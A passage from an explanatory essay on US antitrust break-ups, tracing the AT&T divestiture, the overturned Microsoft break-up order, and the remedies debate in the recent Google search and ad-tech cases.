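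Regulators had meanwhile proved unable to make AT&T treat its rivals fairly. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for the company testified that the agency had never been able to enforce the law against it. The FCC had too little money and staff and struggled to get information out of AT&T, which made it hard to check whether the company was connecting competitors on fair terms. The agency had also said in the early 1970s that it could not effectively regulate Western Electric's prices.

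### The second suit

William Saxbe became attorney general in January 1974, after Watergate had badly damaged confidence in the Justice Department. Many of its antitrust lawyers had wanted another case against AT&T since the 1960s, partly because the 1956 settlement had brought them so much criticism, and Saxbe was eager to bring one. On 20 November 1974 the department charged AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories with monopolization. This time it asked the court to separate the local companies, as well as Western Electric, from AT&T.

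AT&T then argued that its conduct was a matter for the FCC, not an antitrust court, and such disputes stopped the exchange of evidence for more than 30 months. Greene took over in 1978 and rejected the argument. He made the two sides set out their claims in more and more detail until they had agreed on many of the facts and sorted the rest into 82 episodes. The trial opened on 15 January 1981. The government called close to 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250, and boxes of documents were stacked in the courthouse corridor.

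Ronald Reagan became president five days after the trial opened, and much of his cabinet wanted to end it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's department argued in a paper that a break-up would endanger military communications, and AT&T's lawyers submitted the paper as evidence. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige thought Congress should decide how much competition telephone service should have, and his officials wanted an undivided AT&T to compete with Japanese manufacturers. A task force from several departments, not including Justice, formally recommended that Reagan order the case dropped.

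Reagan left the decision to William Baxter, a Stanford law professor who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Baxter promised to litigate the case "to the eyeballs". He believed that regulating one part of a company gave it a reason to monopolize others. AT&T could charge the costs of its competitive businesses to local telephone customers, who had no other provider, and then undercut its rivals. Separating the local companies would end this. Shelanski and Sidak's *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries* (2001) describes his general principle as matching the remedy to the offence. The same principle led him to drop the IBM case on the day he settled with AT&T.

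The attorney general, William French Smith, backed Baxter, mainly because he resented other departments interfering in his own, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The suit therefore survived 1981 partly because of Baxter's economic theory and partly because of a dispute between departments, and it could easily have ended as the first one did. Greene was also angry about the interference, and later wrote that AT&T and the Defense Department had collaborated improperly during the case, much as they had in the 1950s.

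### Greene refuses to dismiss the case

When the government finished presenting its evidence, AT&T filed a brief of more than 550 pages asking Greene to dismiss the suit. He refused on 11 September 1981. He wrote that the government's evidence demonstrated that the Bell System had broken the antitrust laws "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time", and that AT&T now had to refute it.

He accepted that the local network was an essential facility, meaning one that competitors need and cannot reasonably build. The law therefore required AT&T to give rivals access on fair terms, though not necessarily on exactly the same terms as Long Lines.

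Greene also provisionally accepted the evidence that local companies bought from Western Electric even when other manufacturers offered better or cheaper equipment. Government experts explained that regulators let the local companies recover their costs from customers, so an overpriced switch cost them nothing and increased Western Electric's profits. Local managers also had a personal reason to go along, because time at AT&T headquarters helped their careers.

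The government did not win on every point. Greene threw out its claims about Western Electric's pricing because its main expert had examined only three or four products in detail. He also put off deciding whether AT&T could defend itself by showing that it had acted reasonably under communications law. But there was no jury, so Greene, who had written this opinion, would also give the verdict.

### Why AT&T settled

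AT&T's executives most wanted to keep Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, which they saw as the company's future. The government wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, and after Greene's ruling the executives thought there was a significant risk that the government would win. They cared less about the local companies, whose profits depended on money from long-distance calls. If competition with MCI forced long-distance prices down, that money would shrink. Earlier executives had considered any break-up unthinkable, but their successors began to see the local companies as the part to give up.

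AT&T's leaders still hoped that Congress would rescue the company. In October 1981 the Senate passed a telecommunications bill that would not have required AT&T to divest anything. Tim Wirth, who chaired the House subcommittee on telecommunications, opposed it and introduced a tougher bill. A critical report from his office in November helped convince them that Congress would not save the company.

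A settlement could also free AT&T from the 1956 decree, which barred it from selling computers. The ban had seemed unimportant in 1956, but it now kept AT&T out of a large and fast-growing market where IBM and Xerox were already competing.

Under the agreement of 8 January 1982, AT&T would give up the local telephone business of its 22 operating companies. It would keep Long Lines, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and the 1956 restrictions would end. The agreement also stated that it was neither an admission by AT&T nor evidence against it, which was useful to AT&T because competitors were suing it.

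The separated local companies would have to give every long-distance company connections equal to AT&T's in type, quality and price. They could not offer long-distance service or make equipment themselves. These bans were meant to remove their motive to discriminate, since a company that sells no long-distance calls gains nothing by making MCI's calls worse.

### The judge reviews the deal

The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a judge to decide whether a government antitrust settlement is in the public interest before it takes effect. The Justice Department must first publish the proposed decree, explain how it would affect competition, and allow 60 days for public comment. Congress wanted to stop courts from approving whatever the department and a powerful defendant had agreed to in private. Greene evidently saw the 1956 decree as a product of that kind of influence.

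AT&T and the Justice Department tried to avoid the Tunney Act review. They took the agreement to the New Jersey court and presented it as a change to the 1956 decree, and a judge there approved it three days later. In Washington they filed only a notice that the second suit was over. Greene did not let the dismissal take effect. He called their reasoning "disingenuous", and they agreed to follow the Act's procedure. The New Jersey judge transferred his case to Greene, who cancelled the earlier approval and then received more than 600 comments.

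A judge reviewing a settlement has less freedom than one who has found a company guilty. If judges insisted on everything they might have ordered after a verdict, defendants would have no reason to settle. But Greene thought he should look harder than usual at this agreement, given AT&T's size and its history with the government. He had also heard well over 90 percent of the evidence.

Greene considered two main alternatives. The first was to separate Western Electric and Bell Laboratories from AT&T. That would have left AT&T in control of both local and long-distance service, and the government's evidence was strongest on long distance. The separation might also have damaged research at Bell Laboratories, which benefited from working closely with a manufacturer and with telephone companies. The second was to leave AT&T whole and forbid specific practices. Greene doubted that anyone could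 write such an order, because for thirty years AT&T had apparently moved on to a new tactic whenever regulators or courts blocked an old one. To enforce the order, the court would have had to set up its own version of the FCC bureau that had already failed.

Crandall disagrees, arguing that the FCC could have achieved at least as good a result with a simple rule, without the disruption of a break-up, and that it deserved to be a defendant alongside AT&T. The FCC did share the blame, but his alternative depends on the FCC enforcing a rule against a company that still had a strong incentive to break it. Two former FCC officials had testified that the agency could not do that.

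State regulators also objected, saying the reorganization needed their approval under state law. Greene replied that a federal court order under the Sherman Act overrides conflicting state laws. Otherwise, any one state could have blocked the break-up of a national company.

On 11 August 1982 Judge Greene announced that he would approve the decree if the two sides accepted his changes. He gave the local companies the profitable Yellow Pages directories, whose income could help keep local rates down, and allowed them to sell telephones but not make them. He barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years because he feared that a company that owned the network could also come to dominate the news. He also required his own approval for the reorganization plan and gave himself the power to enforce the decree without a request from the Justice Department.

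The parties accepted, and the decree became a judgment on 24 August. The Supreme Court affirmed it in February 1983 without a full hearing, with three justices dissenting.

### Carrying out the division

Dividing AT&T was much harder than dividing Standard Oil, whose subsidiaries already had separate property. The 22 local companies had separate charters, but they shared buildings, switching equipment, staff and technical knowledge with the rest of the Bell System. Some commenters on the settlement wanted Greene to make the local companies independent immediately, so that they could negotiate with AT&T for themselves. He refused because an immediate separation could have disrupted the telephone network for months or even years.

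AT&T drew up the plan instead, and Greene set rules to protect the local companies. Shared facilities would generally go to whichever side used them more. The future heads of the new companies had to state under oath whether the plan gave them the resources they needed.

On 1 January 1984, the local companies became independent as seven regional groups, nicknamed the Baby Bells. As with Standard Oil, the same stockholders owned all the separated companies at first, but the decree had put the Baby Bells in different businesses from AT&T and required them to treat AT&T's rivals the same as AT&T.

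Greene supervised the decree for another twelve years. A Baby Bell that wanted to enter a forbidden business had to show "no substantial possibility" that it could use its local monopoly to hold back competition there. New technology kept raising questions that the decree had not settled, such as whether a Baby Bell could provide internet service if the data crossed the boundary of its local area. This was one reason for the backlog of requests that Crandall describes.

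Congress replaced the arrangement with the Telecommunications Act in February 1996. The Justice Department asked Greene to end the decree that month, as it announced in *Justice Department Seeks Complete Removal of AT&T Consent Decree* (1996). On 11 April, Greene ordered the decree ended, retroactive to 8 February.

### Was it a bargain or a defeat?

Most newspapers reported the settlement as a victory for AT&T. The company had kept its most profitable businesses, given up the least profitable ones and gained the right to sell computers. Its executives had already been considering which part of the company they could lose with the least harm. On this view, AT&T used the government's lawsuit to reorganize to its own advantage.

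The 1956 decree is a good test of that view because AT&T had a real choice then, and it kept everything. It agreed to a break-up in 1982 only after its other efforts had failed. It had tried to get the second suit moved to the FCC, sought a law from Congress, used the Defense Department's objections and asked Greene to dismiss the case. Settlement talks early in the trial had also failed.

The government also got what Baxter most wanted, which was to separate the local monopoly from the businesses that faced competition. He cared less about who owned Western Electric. AT&T's executives had the opposite priorities, so each side could give up something that the other valued more. Even so, AT&T was negotiating only over how it would be divided.

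AT&T may also have misjudged the value of the local phone companies it was giving up. These "Baby Bells" did well, thanks to higher local rates and the high prices they charged long-distance companies for connections. In 2005 one of them bought AT&T for $16 billion.

AT&T's executives gave in to the pressure partly because they could picture a good future for the company that remained. If Baxter had also insisted on taking Western Electric, they would have had much less reason to settle, and the case could have gone through years of appeals.

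## Microsoft: why a break-up order was made and then undone

AT&T's executives settled partly because they feared losing in court, but Microsoft's executives expected to win on appeal. In June 2000 a judge ordered the company split in two. A year later seven appeals judges unanimously threw out his order, although they agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. Ten weeks after that, the Justice Department, now under a new president, stopped asking for a break-up.

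### Why nearly every PC ran Windows

An operating system is the program that controls a computer's hardware and lets other programs, called applications, run on it. Applications rely on the operating system's ready-made code for tasks such as displaying text. This code differs between operating systems, so a developer must adapt a Windows application before it will run on another one, which is slow and expensive.

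The *Court's Findings of Fact*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued on 5 November 1999, explained how the demand for applications protected Microsoft. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who tried the case without a jury, found that buyers wanted the operating system with the most applications, and developers wrote first for the operating system with the most users. Windows had more than 70,000 applications and Apple's Mac OS about 12,000. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its own system, OS/2 Warp. At its peak OS/2 had about 2,500 applications and 10 percent of the market, and in 1996 IBM stopped trying to compete with Windows.

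Jackson called this obstacle the "applications barrier to entry". With this barrier in place, Microsoft's share of operating systems for PCs with Intel-compatible processors had stayed above 90 percent for a decade and had recently reached at least 95 percent. If Apple's computers were included, the share would still have been above 80 percent.

None of this was illegal. Microsoft may well have won its position fairly, and the government did not claim otherwise. The government sued over how Microsoft kept that position after a way around the barrier appeared.

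### What Microsoft did to Netscape and Java

Software that ran on top of an operating system and offered developers its own ready-made code could reduce their dependence on Windows. Two examples were Netscape's web browser, Navigator, which went on sale in December 1994, and Java, a set of programming tools from Sun Microsystems. Both ran on several operating systems. If developers relied on Navigator's code instead of the code in Windows, their applications would work on any computer with Navigator installed. Buyers could then choose an operating system on price and quality, and Windows would have to compete.

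Navigator could do very little of this in 1995, and developers would not write for it until it had many users, so Microsoft could end the threat by preventing it from gaining them. Microsoft released its own browser, Internet Explorer, in July 1995 and gave it away with Windows. It also took a series of steps that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held illegal in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001).

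The cheapest way to distribute a browser was to have PC makers install it before sale. Microsoft's Windows licences prohibited PC makers from removing Internet Explorer's icon, and many were unwilling to add a second browser because confused customers would make support calls, which cost money. In 1997 Hewlett-Packard wrote to Microsoft that it would have changed suppliers over such restrictions if there had been another supplier. Microsoft also built Internet Explorer into Windows so that PC makers could not remove it. The other cheap way to reach users was through the sign-up software of internet access providers, and Microsoft made exclusive deals with them.

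Apple also depended on Microsoft, because about 90 percent of Mac users who ran an office suite used Microsoft's. In 1997 many people doubted that Apple would survive. That June, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce the cancellation of Office for the Mac. Within a month Apple had agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser, and Microsoft had agreed to keep updating Office for at least five years.

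Microsoft misled Java developers into believing that applications made with the programming tools it gave them would run anywhere, when they ran properly only on Windows. One internal document listed the goal as "Kill cross-platform Java by grow[ing] the polluted Java market." Microsoft also threatened to support a competitor of the chip maker Intel unless Intel stopped helping Sun with Java, and in 1997 Intel gave in.

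Jackson found that consumers had benefited from the contest, because competition from Internet Explorer led Netscape to improve Navigator and stop charging for it. But he thought the harm was greater, partly because other companies had seen what happened to a firm that threatened Windows.

MCI was still in business, and still suing, when AT&T settled. Netscape, however, could no longer afford some of its Java work by 1998, and the internet company America Online bought it before the trial was over. By the test for outside leverage, Microsoft had removed the pressure on itself, and the government was trying to restore it.

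### The suit and the order to split the company

The government had already tried to restrain Microsoft with rules on its conduct. It sued the company in 1994 over its licensing terms and settled the case with a consent decree. In 1997 it accused Microsoft of violating the decree by bundling Internet Explorer with Windows, but in 1998 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Microsoft on the bundling.

By then the Justice Department and a group of states had filed a new suit under the Sherman Act, on 18 May 1998. Jackson moved the case along quickly, limiting each side to 12 main witnesses. The trial began in October 1998 and took 76 days in court. After issuing his findings, he sent the parties to a mediator, Richard Posner, the chief judge of another appeals court, but the talks failed after nearly four months. On 3 April 2000 Jackson ruled that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly,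 tried to monopolize browsers, and tied its browser to Windows.

The Justice Department and a majority of the 19 plaintiff states then proposed a break-up, according to Harvard's *The Microsoft Case Seminar*. Jackson adopted the proposal almost unchanged on 7 June 2000. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2000) ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-systems company, with Windows, and an applications company, with Office, Internet Explorer and everything else. Where both used the same code, the applications company would own it and the operating-systems company would have a free licence.

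This was a vertical division that would have left Windows in a single company with the same 95 percent of the market. The government hoped that an independent applications company would want to sell Office on as many operating systems as possible, and that a rival system with Office would have a better chance against Windows.

The order was stricter about ownership than the Standard Oil decree. Rockefeller kept shares in every piece of his company, but Microsoft's largest inside shareholders, such as Gates, could have kept shares in only one of the two new companies. The order would also have barred the two companies from merging, sharing officers or directors, or giving each other better terms than they gave outsiders. Conduct rules would have applied until the split and for up to three years afterwards. For example, they would have barred Microsoft from retaliating against PC makers that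 promoted rival software, and required it to give outside developers the technical information its own developers used.

Jackson wrote in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2000) that he had reluctantly decided to break up Microsoft because the company would not accept that it had broken the law, was still doing business as before, and had proved untrustworthy when he gave it an earlier order. He added that the government had won, and "for that reason alone" had some right to the remedy it preferred.

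He suspended the order while Microsoft appealed, so neither the break-up nor the conduct rules ever took effect. He also tried to send the federal case straight to the Supreme Court, which declined to take it. The case went instead to the D.C. Circuit, which had ruled for Microsoft in 1998.

### What the appeals court decided

All seven judges joined a single opinion on 28 June 2001. They upheld only part of Jackson's ruling on whether Microsoft had broken the law.

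| Claim | Jackson, April 2000 | D.C. Circuit, June 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegally maintaining the Windows monopoly | Proved | Mostly upheld |
| Attempting to monopolize browsers | Proved | Reversed |
| Tying Internet Explorer to Windows | Proved | Returned for a decision under a stricter test |

The browser claim failed because the government had not properly defined the browser market or shown that new browsers would struggle to enter it. On the Windows claim, the court removed a few items from the list of illegal acts. For example, it ruled that Microsoft had not broken the law by writing its own version of the software that runs Java applications, because that version was faster than Sun's.

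The judges then cancelled the whole remedy, partly because Jackson had not held a hearing where witnesses could testify about it. Microsoft had offered 23 witnesses, including Crandall, who had counted past break-ups, and another economist, who predicted that a split would triple the price of Windows. Jackson thought such predictions were nearly worthless and that only experience would settle the matter. The D.C. Circuit replied that disagreements about the future are still factual disputes, and that a defendant has a right to be heard on them before a court divides the company.

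Jackson had also given too little explanation for the break-up. The Supreme Court requires an antitrust remedy to end the illegal monopoly, take away what the company gained by breaking the law, and prevent a repeat. Jackson said in one sentence that the plan would stop the illegal conduct, prevent it from recurring and revive competition, but he did not explain how. Most of his reasons concerned Microsoft's attitude.

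The appeals court also undid the order because the verdict had changed. Jackson had designed the order for three violations, and only one remained. The court could not tell whether he would have divided the company for that one alone.

Jackson had also talked privately to reporters from September 1999, two months before he issued his findings, on condition that they publish nothing until he had given judgment. According to their accounts, he compared Microsoft's claims of innocence to those of gang members convicted in a murder case, and said Gates had "a Napoleonic concept of himself and his company". Asked about further hearings on the remedy, he said, "The case is over. They lost." In February 2000 he had told reporters that he doubted he was competent to restructure the company. He later explained why he had changed his mind by telling a story about a trainer who hits a mule on the head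 to get its attention.

The appeals judges called these violations of judicial ethics "deliberate, repeated, egregious, and flagrant". They found no sign that he was actually biased, but held that a reasonable person could doubt his impartiality. They removed him from the case as of the date of the break-up order, so his earlier findings stood. They sent the remedy to a new judge.

### The link between the conduct and the monopoly

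The most lasting part of the opinion was its advice to that judge about causation, that is, whether Microsoft had kept its monopoly because of what it did to Netscape and Java.

Microsoft argued that the government had never proved that its conduct preserved its monopoly. Jackson had written that there was "insufficient evidence" that Navigator and Java would already have created real competition if Microsoft had left them alone. The appeals court decided that the government did not need such proof to show a violation. The government only had to show that the conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly, and that Navigator and Java were potential threats when Microsoft acted. Nobody can reconstruct how a product would have developed if a monopolist hadn't suppressed it. If the law required that proof, monopolists would have a reason to suppress rivals as early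 as possible.

The judges admitted that this test was nearly toothless. They wrote that a break-up requires a clearer indication that the illegal conduct did much to create or preserve the monopoly, because a break-up is meant to eliminate the monopoly altogether. If the new judge was not convinced of that link, an order to stop the conduct might be all that was justified. Judges in later cases, including those against Google, have relied on this passage.

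The court also told the new judge to consider whether Microsoft could be divided. Most companies that courts had broken up were built by merger, but Microsoft said it had grown as one company, with one sales force, one research organization and one legal department, and a split might mean duplicating each of them. The appeals judges compared Microsoft to United Shoe Machinery, which had a single plant.

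### Which problems another judge could have avoided

A more careful judge would have avoided most of the mistakes that got the order overturned. Jackson could have held a hearing, explained the order more fully and refused interviews. Greene had been far more thorough before he approved the break-up of AT&T. The government was as much to blame as Jackson for the failed browser claim, which a narrower case would have left out.

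Any judge would have found it hard to determine whether Microsoft's conduct had preserved its monopoly. Microsoft acted against Netscape and Java before either was a real substitute for Windows, so there was bound to be little evidence of what they might have become. The court resolved that uncertainty against Microsoft when deciding whether it had broken the law, but put much of the burden of proof back on the government when considering a break-up. This is reasonable because dividing a company is costly and hard to reverse, and pointless if the company would have had its monopoly anyway. But a monopolist that attacks its rivals early enough may therefore be found liable and still be fairly safe from a break-up.

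Delay was another problem, and more careful handling could not have solved it. The case took three years from complaint to appeal, which is fast for a case of its size, but by then six years had passed since the first conduct at issue. The judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and that a court might be trying to restore competition in a market that had changed completely.

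It is less certain how hard Microsoft would have been to divide, because no court heard the evidence. Windows and Office were separate products with separate prices, and the government's experts thought the plan workable. Shelanski and Sidak, writing between Jackson's order and the appeal, cautioned that proving a violation does not guarantee success in designing a remedy. The appeals court left a break-up legally possible, but the government would have had to win a second trial to get one.

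### A new administration settles

George W. Bush, who had suggested during his campaign that he was unenthusiastic about the case, became president in January 2001. Even so, government lawyers defended the break-up order before the appeals court that February, when the Justice Department's antitrust division still had an acting head.

On 11 July, soon after the June ruling, Microsoft offered PC makers more freedom to arrange the Windows desktop, and on 7 August it asked the Supreme Court to take the case (CNNMoney, *Microsoft case in brief*, 2001). Many people saw the request as an attempt to keep the courts from interfering with the launch of Windows XP, according to The Independent's *US government U-turn spells defeat for Microsoft break-up*. The Supreme Court rejected the request that autumn.

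On 6 September 2001 the Justice Department (2001) announced that it would no longer seek a break-up and would drop the tying claim. It would instead ask for rules modelled on the temporary ones in Jackson's order. It cited the appeals court's opinion and the need for "prompt, effective and certain relief". In an Associated Press report, *Justice Department drops Microsoft case*, Gullo (2001) described the decision as a reversal of the Clinton administration's strategy.

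The department and Microsoft reached a settlement on 2 November 2001. It let PC makers install and promote rival browsers and hide Internet Explorer's icon without retaliation from Microsoft. Microsoft had to publish the technical details that its browser and similar programs relied on to work with Windows, and license those that servers needed to communicate with Windows PCs. A committee of three technical experts would check that Microsoft complied. Microsoft did not have to remove Internet Explorer's code from Windows.

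Nine states accepted the settlement, but nine others and the District of Columbia considered it too weak and continued the case before the new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. They asked her to make Microsoft sell a version of Windows without the added programs and to license Office for use on other operating systems. After a separate trial on the remedy, she rejected most of their requests in November 2002 and approved a decree close to the settlement.

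Only Massachusetts pursued its appeal to the end. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in June 2004, in an opinion by Chief Judge Ginsburg. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee (2005), in *U.S. v. Microsoft*, considered that the end of the litigation. The decree was meant to last five years, but the district court extended it, mainly because Microsoft was slow to write usable technical documents for the companies licensing its server technology. It ended on 12 May 2011.

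### Was it the court or the election?

The appeals court had already cancelled the break-up order when the Justice Department gave up on it. The decision was unanimous, and the judges included appointees of both parties. To get another order, any administration would have needed to prove a stronger causal link, and Jackson had already found the evidence insufficient.

The best evidence that the court's ruling mattered most is that even the states that rejected the settlement did not ask for a break-up. They did not answer to Bush, most of their attorneys general were Democrats, and they thought he had let Microsoft off lightly.

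However, the ruling did not require the department to give up on a break-up. The department could have asked for the hearing that Jackson had refused to hold, but it dropped the demand before the new judge had heard any evidence. This also reduced the department's bargaining power, because a company facing a possible break-up will usually accept tougher rules to avoid it. A Democratic administration might have maintained the threat, though it too would have known how weak its position was.

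The ruling therefore made a break-up unlikely whoever was president, and the election probably removed what chance was left. The election may have had more effect on how strict the settlement was. Nobody can be sure how much each mattered, because the department cited the court's opinion as a reason for a decision that the new president's appointees may have preferred anyway.

### Did the case restrain Microsoft anyway?

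Some antitrust lawyers and scholars argue that the government got much of what it wanted without a break-up. Google was founded in September 1998, four months after the suit began. In the early 2000s more than 90 percent of web users had Internet Explorer, so nearly all Google users reached it through Microsoft's software. Microsoft could have made Google slow or hard to find, much as it had done to Netscape, but it did not. On this view, its executives held back because they had just been through a trial and were bound by a decree.

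Some direct evidence supports this. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista put Google's program for searching files on a PC at a disadvantage, and Microsoft changed Vista after the officials enforcing the decree took up the complaint. Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him, and that without it people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Google's Android. He may have been partly excusing a business failure, but he had little reason to exaggerate the effect of a lawsuit he thought unjustified.

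Sceptics point out that the decree did not achieve the suit's aim. Windows still ran on around 90 percent of PCs when the decree ended, and neither Netscape nor Java had opened the market. Google also needed Microsoft less than Netscape had, because anyone could use it by typing in its address, without installing anything. When Microsoft made its own search engine the usual default in a new version of Internet Explorer in 2006, the Justice Department saw no violation because users could easily change the setting, and Google kept growing. Smartphones later did far more than the decree to reduce the importance of Windows.

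The comparison is complicated because some of Microsoft's caution may have been a response to the European Commission, which fined the company €497 million in 2004 and imposed its own rules.

The 2007 complaint, though about a minor product, shows that the decree could restrain Microsoft. The larger claim, that Google would have failed without the case, depends on how Microsoft would have behaved without it, which we can't know. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the case probably made Microsoft more cautious towards new rivals when it could still have hurt them, but did not end the Windows monopoly.

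## What a court must find before it divides a company

The appeals court in the Microsoft case called for stronger proof of causation for a break-up than for a finding that the company broke the law. Older Supreme Court rulings emphasized instead that courts have a duty to end a monopoly once a company has monopolized a market. The Supreme Court has not reconciled these two positions. In 2025 and 2026, two federal judges refused to divide Google.

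### The duty to end the monopoly

Two weeks after it broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the Supreme Court ruled that the American Tobacco Company had also violated the Sherman Act. It ranked three aims for a remedy: giving full effect to the law, doing so with as little harm to the public as possible, and considering the interests of property owners. The Court told the lower court to look for a workable plan. If that court found none, it had to impose one of two measures that the justices thought might hurt the public.

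The Court applied this ranking strictly in 1961, in a case about the chemical company du Pont, which had illegally acquired a large block of General Motors shares. The trial judge let du Pont keep the shares but passed their votes to its own stockholders. He feared that a sale would hurt innocent investors by bringing heavy taxes and pushing down share prices. The Supreme Court ordered a sale anyway. It held that a judge may consider hardship only when choosing between effective remedies, and must resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour.

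In 1953, a trial judge chose not to break up United Shoe Machinery, the company with a single plant, and instead changed the terms on which it leased machines to shoemakers. In 1968, the Supreme Court ruled that if such a decree has failed to restore competition, the trial court must find another that will. The company then had to give up some of its assets.

The Department of Justice relies on all three cases in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in the Google search case. It argues that Congress outlawed monopolization and told the courts to stop it, and that a decree that leaves the monopoly standing does not do so. It also argues that a judge has no authority to reconsider Congress's decision that competition is worth its disadvantages. It follows from these premises that a judge must order a break-up if nothing else would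 end the monopoly.

### The case for stronger proof

The opposing argument is that a judge should order a break-up only on clear evidence that the offence did much to create or preserve the monopoly. Under the Microsoft ruling, the government has to prove little at trial, and a company can break the law and still owe its monopoly mainly to a better product. A remedy is supposed to undo the effects of the offence, but a break-up can also take away what the company earned lawfully.

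Judges who favour caution also cite a 2004 Supreme Court warning that no court should make a company deal with its rivals on terms the court cannot explain or reasonably supervise. But that warning applies at least as much to conduct rules, which usually need more supervision than a sale.

Much of the disagreement stems from differences in what made each monopoly illegal. Du Pont's offence was owning shares in General Motors, so selling them undid the offence, and no one had to work out what General Motors would have bought from du Pont without the shareholding. Standard Oil's holding company was likewise the violation itself. When a company has broken the law through its contracts, the obvious remedy is to ban them. This distinction explains why a court might follow both sets of rulings, but it does not fit United Shoe. That company's main offence lay in its leases, yet the Supreme Court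 told the trial judge to go further if changing them had not worked.

### Google's monopoly in search

The government sued Google over search in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. Google handled about 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent by 2020. Microsoft's Bing, the next largest, had 6 percent.

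Google was paying more than $26 billion a year to companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla to make Google their default search engine. Mehta found that these exclusive agreements closed off about half the market. They also deprived rivals of data. A search engine improves by recording what people look for and which results they choose, so one with few users has trouble becoming good enough to attract more.

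The government asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser. Many people search from their browser, so a new owner could have made another search engine the default. Mehta refused on 2 September 2025. He wrote that Google had not used Chrome to impose any of the illegal restraints. Following the Microsoft ruling, he also thought the government had not tied Google's dominance closely enough to the illegal agreements to justify forcing a sale.

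The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained its general approach in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment on 5 December. The court quoted the Microsoft court's statement that an exclusionary act does not by itself justify every feasible remedy, and the du Pont rule that doubts go in the government's favour. In practice, it rejected any remedy that lacked enough evidence, and gave the government the benefit of the doubt on the terms of those it accepted. It therefore applied du Pont much more weakly than the Supreme Court had, because the government still had to prove that each measure was justified.

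Google can keep Chrome, but it must stop making exclusive agreements and give competitors some of its data, including information about its index of web pages and how people use its results. It must also supply competitors with search results and text advertisements while they build their own. To qualify, a competitor must meet security standards and show each year that it still plans to compete. A technical committee helps the government enforce the order.

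### Chatbots as a reason for restraint

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, changed the case against Google between the 2023 trial and the 2025 hearing on remedies. No witness at the trial testified that AI chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the hearing presented that threat as central to the dispute, because people had begun asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google.

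Mehta thought new competition might weaken Google without more drastic measures. But he worried that Google would use its position in search to dominate AI, so he extended the order to Google's AI products that answer questions on a wide range of subjects. AI companies can also qualify for the data Google must share, and he said OpenAI would have no trouble qualifying.

Judge Mehta's decision to extend the order is easier to defend than his reliance on new competition. AI companies also need to reach people through phones and browsers, and Mehta let Google keep paying for default positions as long as the agreements were not exclusive and were limited to one year at a time. Rivals can bid every year, but Google can usually outbid them.

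Cooper, Fletcher, Gaynor and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae*, explain why Google can outbid a rival for the default position even if the rival's search engine is just as good. A monopoly earns more than competing firms would earn between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that Google makes $10 billion a year as a monopolist, and that it and a rival would each make $3 billion if the rival won the default position. The rival would pay at most $3 billion for the position. Google would pay up to $7 billion, because that is what it would lose.

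One proposal would let Google pay for default positions on only a fraction of devices, so that rivals could compete for the rest. Phone and browser makers would keep part of their income from Google. The loss of that income was one of Judge Mehta's main concerns.

### The appeal does not ask for Chrome

Google appealed against both the monopoly finding and the remedy, and the government cross-appealed. In their brief of 21 October 2026, the Department of Justice and its co-plaintiff states ask the D.C. Circuit to overturn Mehta's refusal to ban Google's payments for search distribution, and otherwise to uphold his judgment. The federal government, at least, is therefore no longer seeking a break-up in the search case, although press reports had suggested that it would try again to force the sale of Chrome. Colorado and other states, which brought a parallel suit, filed a separate brief.

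Mehta had said that a payment ban could help restore competition, and that distributors would otherwise have a reason to stay with Google. He rejected the ban mainly because distributors would lose income, which might lead to worse or more expensive phones and browsers. He also cited a study predicting that a ban would cut Google's market share significantly but leave consumers worse off, because most of them prefer Google. The study did not try to measure the long-term benefits of competition.

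Mehta considered the harm to distributors without first deciding whether his remedy would work if the payments continued. The government argues that this reverses the priorities set in 1911. Its lawyers warn that his approach could give the most successful monopolists the weakest remedies. The longer a monopoly lasts, the more other companies depend on its money, and the further its product pulls ahead of rivals that never had enough users to improve.

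That is a serious objection, and Mehta's own doubts support it. He wrote that he hoped Google would not simply outbid its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to end the monopoly. But if the du Pont rule requires a judge to order whatever is needed to restore competition, someone has to establish what is needed, and economists often disagree about that.

The D.C. Circuit had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its brief. The court's decision could affect future break-ups even though Chrome is not at stake. If the court agrees that judges must ensure a remedy is effective before they consider who will be hurt, a government seeking a break-up could use the same reasoning. If the court instead overturns the finding that Google held a monopoly, the whole remedy will be thrown out.

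### Why Google kept its advertising exchange

The second case against Google seemed better suited to a break-up. When someone opens a news article, the publisher's software, called an ad server, chooses an advertisement in a fraction of a second. It can request bids from an exchange, where advertisers compete for the space. Google owned both the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX.

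In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had monopolized both markets and illegally tied the two products together. She cited an estimate that Google's ad server handled 91 percent of such advertisements worldwide in 2022, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026). For more than a decade, AdX had kept 20 percent of what advertisers paid, a fee that competition would normally have forced it to cut.

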